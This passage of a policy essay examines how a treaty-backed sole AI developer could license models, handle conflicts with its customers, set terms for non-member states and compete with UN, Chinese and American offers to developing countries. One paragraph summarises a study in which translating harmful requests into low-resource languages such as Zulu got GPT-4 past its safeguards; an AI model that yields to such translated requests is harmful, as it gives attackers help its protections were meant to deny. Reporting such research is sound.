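| Territory | The licence covers certain countries only | Sales in Africa |
| Royalty by income | The fee rises with the wealth of the country where the product is sold | No fee in Malawi, a high one in Switzerland |
| Safety conditions | The user must take precautions or lose the licence | Reporting side effects within a week |
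| Compulsory licence | A government allows use without the owner's consent | A local factory makes the drug during an epidemic |

A company won't build a factory if the developer can cancel its licence at will, so the treaty should list the safety breaches that justify cancellation and allow time to correct them. A chatbot built on the developer's model could harm many people in a day, so it makes sense to suspend its licence faster.

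### ITER, the Medicines Patent Pool and TRIPS

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in France. Under their 2006 agreement, a member generally owns what it invents for the project, but must give the others a free and permanent licence for publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion power, it must offer them licences on terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else. For other uses, the agreement encourages members to agree on licences.

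The Medicines Patent Pool, which the global health agency Unitaid founded in 2010, asks drug companies for voluntary licences so that several manufacturers can make cheap generic versions for a list of poorer countries. Its 2021 agreement with Pfizer on a Covid-19 pill covered 95 countries with about 53% of the world's population, but not Brazil. It did not get its first licence for a cancer drug, Novartis's nilotinib, until 2022. The Pool depends on companies' willingness to grant licences, and they are least willing to do so for middle-income countries where they hope to sell at a profit.

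TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, lets governments grant compulsory licences, which allow others to use an invention without the owner's consent. The owner must be paid adequately, and in most cases there must first be an attempt to negotiate. In 2012 India licensed a local company to make Bayer's cancer drug sorafenib. The price fell 97%, from about 280,000 rupees a month to 8,800, and the company had to pay Bayer a royalty of 6%, later raised to 7%.

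A country without factories benefits less from compulsory licensing, because such licences normally serve mainly the domestic market. WTO members created an exception for exports in 2003, but it is so cumbersome that in its first 20 years only Rwanda imported medicine under it.

| | ITER | Medicines Patent Pool | TRIPS compulsory licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets a licence | All members | Selected generic manufacturers | Whomever the government chooses |
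| Payment | None for public research | Often none in the poorest countries | "Adequate remuneration" |
| Can the owner refuse? | Not for public research | Yes | No |

A sole developer could borrow from all of these. Free use for public research would suit members with strong universities, while the Pool's system of approved manufacturers would suit members without a drug industry. Compulsory licences would protect both groups if the developer became unreasonable. However, the developer might have the same legal immunity as the United Nations, whose property is safe from expropriation and similar interference, so the treaty would have to state that compulsory licences apply to its patents. Such a licence would also give a government only the right to use the invention, not the model that made it or any unpublished know-how.

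### One cancer drug under three licences

Suppose the sole developer's model designs a drug that could help a million cancer patients a year: 200,000 in rich countries, 500,000 in middle-income countries and 300,000 in poor ones. Trials take six years and cost $1 billion, and making and delivering the drug costs $500 per patient. These figures and the prices and patient numbers below are invented.

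If the design is in the public domain, no company can keep competitors out, so none wants to pay for the trials. Governments take three years to agree on funding. The drug then sells at cost, and 750,000 patients a year receive it, including 400,000 in middle-income countries and 150,000 in poor ones.

Under an open licence, the developer pays for the trials at once from a fund set up in advance, and any approved manufacturer may sell the drug. To recover its $1 billion over ten years, the developer needs $100 million a year. A royalty of $450 per patient in rich countries and $25 in middle-income countries would raise exactly that amount. I assume these small additions to the price don't exclude any patients.

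Under an exclusive licence, one company pays for the trials and starts them immediately. It charges $50,000 for the drug in rich countries and $5,000 in middle-income countries, where only 100,000 patients can get it. It does not sell the drug in poor countries.

| | Public domain | Open licence | Exclusive licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sales after discovery | Year 9 | Year 6 | Year 6 |
| Price in rich countries | $500 | $950 | $50,000 |
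| Price in middle-income countries | $500 | $525 | $5,000 |
| Price in poor countries | $500 | $500 | Not sold |
| Patients treated by year 9 | 0 | 2.25 million | 0.9 million |
| Patients treated by year 11 | 1.5 million | 3.75 million | 1.5 million |
| Patients treated by year 15 | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 2.7 million |

The exclusive licence does better than the public domain for the first 11 years, which is a long time for someone with cancer, but much worse after that. The open licence does best throughout, but mainly because the developer already had the money for the trials. With the same funding, a public-domain drug could also go on sale in year 6, and taxpayers would pay the $1 billion instead of patients and insurers.

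The royalty has to be a fixed sum rather than the percentage of sales that licences often charge. If 200,000 patients a year each pay $500, a 10% royalty brings in only $10 million a year, and the developer would need a century to recover its costs.

Most cancer drugs fail in trials. If the developer also had to pay for nine equally expensive failures, the royalties would rise to $4,500 and $250. Rich countries would still pay a tenth of the exclusive price, but some patients in middle-income countries could no longer afford the drug. Drug companies use their high prices to cover such failures and pay for research. Quinn (2026) warns in *The Patent Disclosure Trap* that AI could weaken the economic basis for discovering medicines.

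Both the royalty and the exclusive licence normally rest on a patent, which the drug might not get if a model invented it. The developer could charge for its trial data instead. For a new chemical drug, American law generally gives whoever ran the trials five years before a generic manufacturer can rely on the results. Recovering $1 billion in five years would double the original royalties, to $900 and $50. Even if anyone can make the molecule, other companies could patent improvements, such as a better dose or a pill instead of an injection. An open licence, unlike the public domain, can require users to share their improvements on the same terms.

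### When the supplier is also a competitor

A drug company that wanted to use the sole developer's model would have to tell the developer which protein it hoped to target. If the developer shared its logs with its own drug division, the staff there could ask the same model about the same protein. Judging by the two papers on one open question, they might well get the same answer, and they could file the patent first.

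The developer could also favour its own division in less obvious ways. It could give the division each new model six months early, reject a rival's application on safety grounds, or overcharge outside customers for computing. If a project used computing that cost the developer $10 million and it charged outside customers $50 million, the division would start with a $40 million advantage. Under the treaty, customers could not avoid any of this by switching to another supplier.

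Intelsat had a milder version of this conflict. Its manager was COMSAT, an American company that also held the largest share and chose the contractors. The other members protected themselves by requiring the committee's approval for every contract over $500,000, and COMSAT eventually lost the management role under the permanent agreement. Under Forethought's plan, the AI companies that the organisation hires could have the same conflict. They would know before anyone else what the next model could do, and would presumably still want to sell their own products.

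The cleanest remedy is separation, in which the treaty could forbid the developer and its contractors to sell drugs, software or anything else that competes with their customers. American antitrust authorities did something similar in 1956, when they confined the telephone monopoly AT&T largely to telecommunications and made it license its existing patents, most of them free of charge. But a complete ban would also stop the developer from making products that no company wants to make, such as a treatment for a disease that mainly affects poor people. The treaty could allow such a project if the developer first advertised it and no company took it on.

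If members wanted the developer to keep its own products, they could settle for requiring equal terms. Its divisions would get the same models as outsiders, on the same day and at the same price, and would have no access to customers' logs. Amazon made a comparable promise to the European Commission in 2022, when it agreed not to use other sellers' private data to compete with them. Inspectors could check for equal treatment by sending identical requests from an internal account and a customer's account. They would find it harder to detect employees sharing customers' ideas in conversation, so I think separation is safer.

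Customers would also need somewhere to appeal. Intelsat sent legal disputes between members and the organisation to arbitration, but a small company that had lost access to a model might go bankrupt before arbitrators decided its case. An appeal panel could restore access within days while it examined the case, unless the developer showed a serious danger. The panel would need its own technical experts and the right to see the developer's evidence, since safety would be the easiest excuse for shutting out a competitor. If the panel found an abuse, it could order a licence and set the price. When an authority has found anticompetitive conduct, TRIPS already makes compulsory licences easier to grant and lifts the usual limit on exports.

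## Terms for states outside the organisation

Licences and appeals help only countries that join the treaty, and some may never want to. A government might not want to pay for the organisation, or might distrust the state with the most votes. An illegal training run could still take place on its territory, so the treaty also needs terms for states that don't join.

### Forethought's three groups

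Forethought's draft treaty has different terms for three groups of states. Member states have joined the treaty, help to fund the organisation and have a vote. Non-members in good standing stay outside the organisation but keep to the ban on frontier training. The remaining states break the ban or can't show that they are keeping it.

| | Members | Non-members in good standing | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|
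| Profit | A share in proportion to investment, plus part of the 10% for states in good standing | Part of the 10% | None |
| Decisions | Votes | No promise of a say | No say |
| Models | At least the access that non-members get | Cheap, restricted access to models the organisation has opened up | None |
| Advanced chips | Can buy them | No promise | None |
| AI products | Can trade them | Can trade them | No trade |
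| Sovereignty | A pledge not to use AI to violate it | The same pledge | No pledge |

To be in good standing, a state must not attack members, for instance through their computer networks, and must "verifiably" have stayed below the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP unless it had permission to go above that. A country that has never trained a large model could therefore be placed in the last column if it refused to admit inspectors.

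Only members have a right to buy Nvidia's H100 or anything better, so a non-member might be allowed to train models below the limit but lack the chips to do so. The sovereignty pledge implies a threat, because a government in the last column would know that the organisation had far better AI than its own and had promised nothing about how members would use it. That might frighten the government into obeying the ban, or into building its own models faster.

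Deciding whether a country is in good standing takes two-thirds of the votes, so no decision can pass without the United States, which holds 52%. The draft doesn't say whether countries start in good standing. If they don't, the United States can stop any of them from getting it, and if they do, it can protect an ally that breaks the ban. A panel of inspectors with published criteria would be harder to misuse.

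The United States has already tried sorting countries on its own, through a rule on exports of AI chips and model weights. The rule divided the world into close allies with almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, and a large group in between (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. A country's place depended heavily on its relations with Washington, whereas under Forethought's plan a country could, at least in principle, earn good standing by its conduct.

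### Certificates, chips and expulsion

Hausenloy and colleagues reserve MAGIC's benefits and chips for signatories that obey the rules, so a country that kept the ban without signing would get no more than one that broke it. They want a credible promise from the start that every nation can take part, but this doesn't help a government that distrusts the organisation.

Scher and colleagues propose stricter terms. Under their draft treaty, only parties may own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Parties must also assist, or at least not obstruct, "reasonable measures" to prevent the development of superintelligence in other countries. These terms are closer to coercion than to a bargain, and they follow from the authors' view that a single superintelligence anywhere would endanger everybody.

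*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system with many AI developers instead of a monopoly. An International AI Organization would check whether a country's laws and regulators met minimum safety standards, and would certify the country as a whole instead of its companies. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips and models to those countries. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international aviation safety standards, and can bar the airlines of countries that don't.

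Trager and colleagues also suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Treaty members normally hope that someone else will punish a violator, because punishing means losing trade. Under this rule, a country that kept trading with a violator would risk its own certificate, so members would have to coordinate to avoid punishing it. But if a country with a very large market left, others might decide that trade with it was worth more than their certificates. Scholefield and colleagues therefore think the incentive to join could be powerful if countries like the United States and China adopted such an agreement.

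*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and stopping non-members from undermining the first two commitments. Members that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. The threat is serious because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. O'Keefe admits that the plan would be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry and remained outside.

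This plan also assumes that private companies do most of the development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closer to proposing a sole developer. It proposes denying advanced chips to countries without certified regulation, and suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models together in one large project.

### How generous the terms should be

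If law-abiding outsiders get nearly everything that members get, few countries will pay to join. But if outsiders get almost nothing, a country that doesn't want to join has little to lose by starting its own frontier programme.

In this invented example, country A would gain $20 billion a year by joining, after contributions, or $5 billion from its own programme. Country B has more engineers and trusts the organisation less, so it values joining at $5 billion and its own programme at $10 billion. Each country's choice depends on what good standing is worth.

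| Yearly value of good standing | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | Stays out and keeps the ban | Stays out and keeps the ban |
| $15 billion | Joins | Stays out and keeps the ban |
| $3 billion | Joins | Builds its own frontier models |

The most generous terms preserve the ban but leave nobody paying for the organisation, while the harshest lead to a rival. In this example, any offer worth between $10 billion and $20 billion works. If B's programme were worth $30 billion, no single offer would work, because terms good enough for B would also tempt A to stay out.

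The organisation could then try to make B's programme less valuable by denying it chips and customers. If it divides states into three groups, it can threaten B with these penalties while still treating law-abiding outsiders reasonably well. MAGIC has only two groups, so B would already suffer the penalties for not signing and might as well build its own models.

Penalties can also backfire, since every country the organisation excludes is a potential customer for B. These countries might also join China's rival organisation, which requires only that its members be sovereign, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026).

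### What the organisation can withhold

Rewards and penalties work only if the organisation can withhold something from a country. It can't withhold published science, which outsiders can read as easily as members. Sharing discoveries only with members wouldn't help for long, because a drug design that a hundred governments have seen will soon reach the others. Free science may make the organisation popular, but it gives no country a reason to join or to comply with the ban.

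The organisation can withhold dividends, hosted access and chips, because each payment, account or shipment goes to a particular recipient. Dividends are the easiest to stop, since they go to one treasury. The developer can close a country's accounts within minutes, although some users will still get access through accounts abroad.

The organisation can stop future shipments of chips but can't retrieve those it has already delivered. Suppose a member buys 100,000 H100 chips to run models for its hospitals and ministries, and then leaves the treaty. Running the chips at 40% of their peak speed, it would need about 290 days of training to reach Forethought's limit, but only seven hours to reach MAGIC's. O'Keefe warns that benefits have to be useful enough to attract countries without letting them leave with the means to build what the treaty forbids. The organisation could avoid this risk by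 renting out computing power from data centres in other countries, though members would then depend on those countries.

### What the Montreal Protocol banned

Environmental treaties commonly restrict trade with outside states that don't meet the treaty's requirements, according to *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023). The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and electronics cleaning.

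UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* gives the Montreal Protocol's rules on trade with non-parties. From 1990, parties could not import the main CFCs, or halons for fire extinguishers, from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export to them either. They also had to discourage exports of the technology for making these chemicals. A further ban covered products containing the chemicals. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) lists refrigerators, car air conditioners and insulation boards among them.

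The Protocol had its own version of good standing. States outside the treaty could keep trading if the parties decided that those states fully complied and had submitted data to prove it. Colombia got this exemption from January 1993, but only until the treaty took effect there (UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17B*). UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists later decisions that applied the same provision to countries such as Tajikistan and Haiti in connection with an amendment. Colombia's good standing was therefore temporary, whereas Forethought would let a country keep that status indefinitely and pay it a dividend, which the Protocol never did.

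South Korea, which joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, is the clearest case of a country that trade measures helped to bring in. Its production of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it also exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, much of it to countries that might soon refuse products made with CFCs.

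India and China would not join the Montreal Protocol without financial help. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, when the parties agreed to create a fund to help them switch to other chemicals. The fund began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover the accession of India and China. Once both had joined, the countries still outside had far fewer places left to trade with and more reason to join. By 1997 the Protocol had 163 parties, and only about 120 million people lived in countries outside it.

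The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effect of the trade measures from the effect of the payments. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply, and substitutes for CFCs turned out to be cheaper than industry had expected. The Protocol is good evidence that penalties and payments can work together, but much weaker evidence that penalties alone would persuade a country to give up something it values highly.

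### Why chemicals were easier to police

An inspector can test a refrigerator for CFCs but may be unable to tell whether a circuit board was cleaned with them, because the solvent can leave no detectable trace. The original Montreal Protocol required the parties to consider also banning imports from non-parties of products made with CFCs but not containing them. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible (UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17*). South Korea had already joined by then, partly because of the threat of such a ban, which the parties probably could never have enforced.

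Most goods that involve AI are like the circuit board. Nobody can tell by examining a car which country's model helped design its brakes. Trager and colleagues could reply that customs officers need only know which country the car came from, but companies use AI for so many things that a ban on all goods involving it would amount to a general embargo, which few governments would accept. A narrower ban could cover chips, which officers can inspect, and access to models, which the developer can check in its records.

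The parties to the Montreal Protocol lost little by refusing to trade CFCs with non-parties, because they were giving up CFCs themselves. A sole AI developer would want to sell access to its models, so each country it excluded would reduce its income. Countries that gave up CFCs could also buy other refrigerants, some of them cheaper, whereas a country that gave up its frontier AI programme would have no substitute except the organisation's own models and so would have more reason to cheat.

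Trade restrictions might also conflict with the rules of the World Trade Organization, which generally forbid import bans and require members to treat one another equally. The OECD had found no formal dispute over the Montreal measures by 1997, partly because almost every country had joined. An AI treaty would lack that protection if several large countries stayed outside it. Exempting outsiders in good standing would make the restrictions easier to defend, because they would depend on a country's conduct and not on its membership.

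### Four hard cases

A poor country may want to comply with the ban but have nobody who can inspect a data centre. Even if it has no illegal models, it may be unable to prove this. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation could monitor companies for any government that asked. The country could receive its benefits as soon as it let the inspectors in.

The Montreal Protocol has a committee that tries to help countries in difficulty before anyone considers a penalty, and a government can report its own non-compliance. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *list of implementation committee recommendations* shows that Israel did so in 2025. An AI treaty could use the same procedure for missing inspectors and late reports. It could not offer ten extra years to comply with the ban itself, because a forbidden model might do damage within weeks.

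A harder case is a state where a private company trains a forbidden model. Forethought's condition is that countries have not "themselves" tried to train one, which could let a government escape blame by leaving the work to a friendly company. But punishing the country for every illegal run would be unfair, and would encourage an honest government to hide what it found. It makes more sense to let a government keep its good standing if it had banned such training, stopped the run promptly, reported it and let inspectors confirm that every copy of the weights was destroyed.

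The same rule should apply to members, since many of the companies able to train such a model are in the United States. However, enforcement under Forethought's draft requires two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any penalty for an American company that breaks the rule.

Forethought would cut states that are not in good standing out of "any AI-related trade". If AI helps to design most new drugs, this could deprive patients of treatment because of their government's decision. The Montreal Protocol exempted medical aerosols from its product ban, so people with asthma could still get inhalers. An AI treaty could likewise exempt finished medicines and vaccines. This would save the government some money, but it would not provide the models or chips that matter most to a frontier programme.

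A written exemption may not be enough. American sanctions on Iran exempt medicine, but many banks refused to process payments for it because they feared penalties, and some patients went without their medicine. The treaty should therefore name a bank and a shipping channel in advance. Hosted access for doctors is riskier, because the government could take over their accounts. A hospital could instead send its questions to a laboratory in a member state, which would return only the treatment plan.

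A member that resells access could undermine all of these distinctions. Under the Montreal Protocol, smugglers disguised illegal trade as legal trade by passing off new CFCs as recycled ones. EIA (2025) reports that illegal trade had reached an estimated 10–20% of legal trade by 2005. Access to a model is easier to smuggle than CFCs because it needs no physical transport. If the organisation tied subscription prices to income, an official in a poor member state could profit by selling a cheap account to an excluded company.

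A consultancy that uses the model to write a report for a foreign client may be doing nothing wrong. The treaty should therefore forbid reselling accounts, or unreviewed answers in bulk, and set separate rules for finished work. Caps on accounts and checks on who uses them would catch careless resellers. Members would also need what export control agreements call a "no undercut" policy, under which none sells what another has refused to sell.

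If a government was itself involved, cutting off the whole country would also punish hospitals and schools that had done nothing wrong. The organisation could first withhold the dividend, which would cost the government money without closing anyone else's account.

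## United Nations funds and other offers to developing countries

Most governments have no frontier programme to give up and little chance of starting one, but a sole developer would still need them to keep illegal training runs off their territory. The United Nations, China, the United States and the African Development Bank already offer such countries help with AI without asking for a ban in return, so a sole developer would have to offer something better.

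### The Global Fund for AI

In September 2024, an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which recommended a Global Fund for AI. According to GZERO Media, the fund would collect donations from public and private groups and spend them mainly in countries with few resources for AI.

Days later the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. The Compact did not create the fund, but member states asked Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options", according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, so no government would have to pay. Russia and a few allies, worried about interference in countries' internal affairs rather than about the fund, tried to amend the larger agreement that contained the Compact. The Assembly set their amendment aside by 143 votes to 7.

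Guterres presented his options in July 2025 in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which sorts countries into five tiers. Those in tier 0 have unreliable internet and electricity, few data sets and hardly any specialists. In tier 1, a university or ministry has some basic computing, and a few people are trying out AI in health, farming or schools. Countries in tier 4 train leading models. With an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, the fund could take a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years.

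He counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. Divided equally among them, $3 billion would give each about $33 million. If a country spent a third of that on computing, at $2 an hour per chip, it could run about 155 H100 chips for four years. That is a modest number for a company, but Mills (2026) reports in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* that researchers and developers across Africa have fewer than 1,000 AI chips in total.

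One suggested source of money is a donation by large technology platforms of 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. To raise $3 billion, they would need $6 trillion in transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower one. Guterres compares this to the airline ticket charge that helps to fund Unitaid, which has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006. At that pace, raising $3 billion would take more than 20 years. Governments made airlines collect the ticket charge, whereas the platforms could refuse to donate.

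| Step | Sum sought | Who would govern the money |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory body, September 2024 | Not fixed | An independent structure |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Not fixed | Left open |
| Guterres's report, July 2025 | $1 billion to $3 billion | A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and others, including recipients |
| Guterres in New Delhi, February 2026 | $3 billion | No new proposal |

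UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports the last of these steps. Guterres said the target was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. Anthropic, a much smaller company, took in $3 billion every 16 days in the third quarter of 2026.

No pledges or payments to the fund have been reported so far. In July Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for it, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). In September Mills was still asking whether it would ever have "actual capital". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep seeking money for it.

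### What the UN has decided since

The advisory report had also called for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the General Assembly set up both in August 2025. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva for two days in July, with delegations from 163 countries (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*). It had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). This difference matters for a sole developer because its founders would mainly want safety, while its poorer members would mainly want help.

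The meeting produced a summary by its two chairs but no decision about money. They wrote of moving beyond access to AI towards the capacity to develop, shape and govern it. The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, had asked the delegates for more, including the Global Fund, technology transfers and countries' control over how others use their data. The second session is due in New York in May 2027.

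The American government objects to global governance of AI in general. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He did not mention the fund, but without American money it would lack the support of the government whose companies lead the field.

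In November Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and charities give every country a basic level of computing through regional pools of AI chips (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). They also called for more investment in the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

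The UN has delivered some cheaper forms of help. More than 20 countries have nominated training and research centres for a network that it supports. In September it launched a guided method for writing a national AI strategy, which Lesotho is the first to use. According to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, Lesotho is starting with the question of how to get access to computing when it has little energy and water to spare. A strategy can help Lesotho decide what to ask for, but someone will still have to fund what it requests.

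### What countries need in order to benefit

The scientific panel's brief on capacity-building, published shortly before the Bridgetown summit, describes three routes. A country can use existing AI systems, adapt models whose weights anyone can download, or build its own. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) quotes the panel's view that the effects of frontier models on economy-wide productivity "remain uncertain". By contrast, there is already documented evidence of benefits from AI made for particular tasks in health and agriculture, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

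This evidence should make a poor country less anxious about giving up frontier training, but it is a weaker guide to what the country would lose without frontier models. Productivity studies take time, so they often describe models that newer ones have replaced. A sole developer's later models might also be far more useful than any available today.

*UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) includes some of the brief's figures. Some two billion people, nearly a quarter of humanity, had no internet access in 2026, so a free account would not help them. From April to June, 28.8% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South.

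Language can be the next obstacle for people who are online. Models do considerably worse in many African languages than in English or French, so a farmer who asks about a sick goat in one of these African languages may get worse advice than a French farmer would from the same model at the same price. The panel recommends testing models in local languages, including dialects, before using them in public services, and native speakers should help to write the tests.

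Safeguards can also be weaker in these languages. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. When they tried several of these languages for each request, GPT-4 helped with 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. GPT-4 is an old model, but the panel still reports that users can bypass protections more easily in some languages. If there were only one developer, this weakness would endanger everyone, because an attacker in any country could translate a request into Zulu.

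Adapting an open model to a local language takes little computing. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 10 billion parameters on a billion extra tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This costs less than $100 in rented chips, if it works the first time. The text costs much more. Paying translators five cents a word for just a million words would cost $50,000, and the team would need far more text than that. The panel says investment is scarcest in data, although countries can reuse good data in many projects.

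Someone also has to decide whether the result is good enough for a hospital, and rich countries don't always manage this well either. Among members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, 83% have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before a public office starts using a system.

### Offers from China, the United States and the African Development Bank

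China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Most are low- and middle-income countries, according to Mills, and the organisation emphasises technology transfer and development. It has delivered little so far. At the signing conference, China's planning agency published a list of successful AI projects in more than 20 countries and a plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing.

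In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to sell American AI abroad as complete packages, with chips, data storage, models, security and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages and the countries they want to sell them to, and the government can support the proposals it approves with loans, guarantees and insurance. The companies must obey American export controls. One stated aim of the programme is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

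A country that buys such a package may get working equipment sooner than it would from a UN fund that has no money. It also risks being cut off by Washington, as foreign users of Anthropic's two newest models were in June. In a Brookings Institution commentary on 1 July, Kerry argued that this embargo had badly hurt the prospects for exporting American AI. The State Department has also offered three awards of $1 million to $50 million under Pax Silica, its supply chain initiative, for a system that speeds up shipments of chips and minerals. The pilot is for Panama's ports, and the awards would do little for a clinic in Malawi.

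The African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative with partners in Nairobi in February 2026. Under the plan, staff first analyse where AI could make a country's economy more productive, then prepare projects for financing, and finally bring together governments and investors to pay for them. UNDP (2026) gives examples such as spoken advice for farmers in their own languages and credit tools for market traders.

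The initiative's name suggests a larger commitment than the two organisations have made. They speak of "orchestrating" $1 billion a year for ten years, a sum that includes money from others. Divided equally among the twenty countries they hope to reach by the end of 2027, that would be $50 million per country a year. They also say the initiative can contribute to 25 million jobs. The $10 billion total comes to $400 per job, so most of the jobs would have to come from other investment. In October they were still moving "from launch to delivery" and had not yet begun with the first five countries.

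### Help without a ban

| Offer | What a country could get | What it has to do | May it train frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund | Grants for skills, data and computing | Propose projects and perhaps meet targets | Yes |
| China's organisation | Cooperation and technology | Sign the agreement | Yes |
| American exports | Chips, models and services, sometimes on credit | Pay and follow American export rules | Yes, if it can get the chips |
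| AI 10 Billion | Help in preparing projects and finding investors | Work with the bank and UNDP | Yes |
| Sole developer | Access, money and research results | Give up frontier training and prove it | No |

The UN's tiers describe a path that any country can in principle follow to the top tier, where it trains its own large models. A treaty with a sole developer would stop countries just below that tier. A country in tier 0 would lose almost nothing for now, since it would need decades of investment to reach the top, but a country in tier 3 would lose a great deal.

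The other offers also affect how much a treaty must offer governments. A government that can get chips, training and money without a ban has less reason to accept one. At present this competition is weak, because so little of the promised help has arrived. Forethought would divide half of its 10% for states in good standing equally among them. If a sole developer made a profit of $1,000 billion in a year, that half would come to $50 billion, or about $263 million for each of 190 states. This is eight times the one-time grant that the UN fund would give each vulnerable country, and the developer could pay it every year. However, neither the UN fund's grants nor the developer's payments exist yet.

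### What a sole developer could take from these plans

The UN fund's steering committee would include people from recipient countries. Forethought does not promise non-members any say, even though the 10% is partly for them. Giving recipients a few votes on spending for training and equipment would not threaten the founders' control over the models.

The developer could also tie its payments to targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. The Global Fund has spent more than $65 billion since 2002. For AI, a target might be a working test of medical models in a country's main languages. Strict targets can hurt the weakest countries most, because a ministry with few staff is more likely to miss them. A first payment without targets could pay for staff.

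Skills take years to build, so countries need money before the developer earns any. Guterres suggests copying the bonds that fund Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, and Gavi can spend the proceeds immediately. The donors' payments then repay the investors. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. The founders of a sole developer could make similar pledges, though they would owe the money even if the developer failed.

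Sharing chips is harder to combine with a ban. The 155 chips that a vulnerable country could run with money from the UN fund would take about six months to reach MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and more than 500 years to reach Forethought's 10²⁷. Under a low limit, even basic capacity-building would need inspectors. The regional pools that the Bridgetown participants want would help, since ten shared data centres are easier to inspect than 92 national ones, but a small country would still have to agree with its neighbours on whose work comes first.

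The treaty must also leave room for adapting open models. The language project above uses about 1/17,000 of the computing that MAGIC's limit allows. But if the treaty also counted the open model's original training, which it might do to prevent distillation, a health ministry that trained such a model on Sesotho could be breaking the law. The developer could avoid this by exempting an approved list of models.

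The terms of hosted access should also account for language, because the same sentence can take several times as many tokens in some languages as in English. Even if the price per token were subsidised and depended on income, speakers of those languages would still pay more for the same question. A sole developer could set quotas and prices per question, or adjust its per-token quotas and prices for each language. It should also have to publish test results for quality and safety in every member's official languages.

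### Access or their own capacity

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that "sharing" can leave recipients dependent, and that poorer countries want control over AI and want to build their own economies on it. They expect the rivalry between the United States and China to make this harder, because each uses gifts to win allies.

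About one in six working-age people in the Global South already uses generative AI, probably mostly foreign models, and their governments have generally allowed it. These users can switch from an American model to a Chinese one if the price rises or the service stops, so accepting foreign AI from a monopoly would be a much bigger step. The Next Web (2026) reports the scientific panel's warning that poorer countries may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on. A treaty could let them inspect and audit the sole developer's models, even though it forbade them to build their own.

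"Capacity" includes a nurse's ability to tell when to distrust a model's advice, as well as a data centre that can train a model. A sole developer has to forbid only frontier training. It could pay for courses for nurses, language data and people to test the model without weakening the ban much. A tier 0 country that got all this along with good access to the model would probably be better off than it is now, and its government might well sign the agreement.

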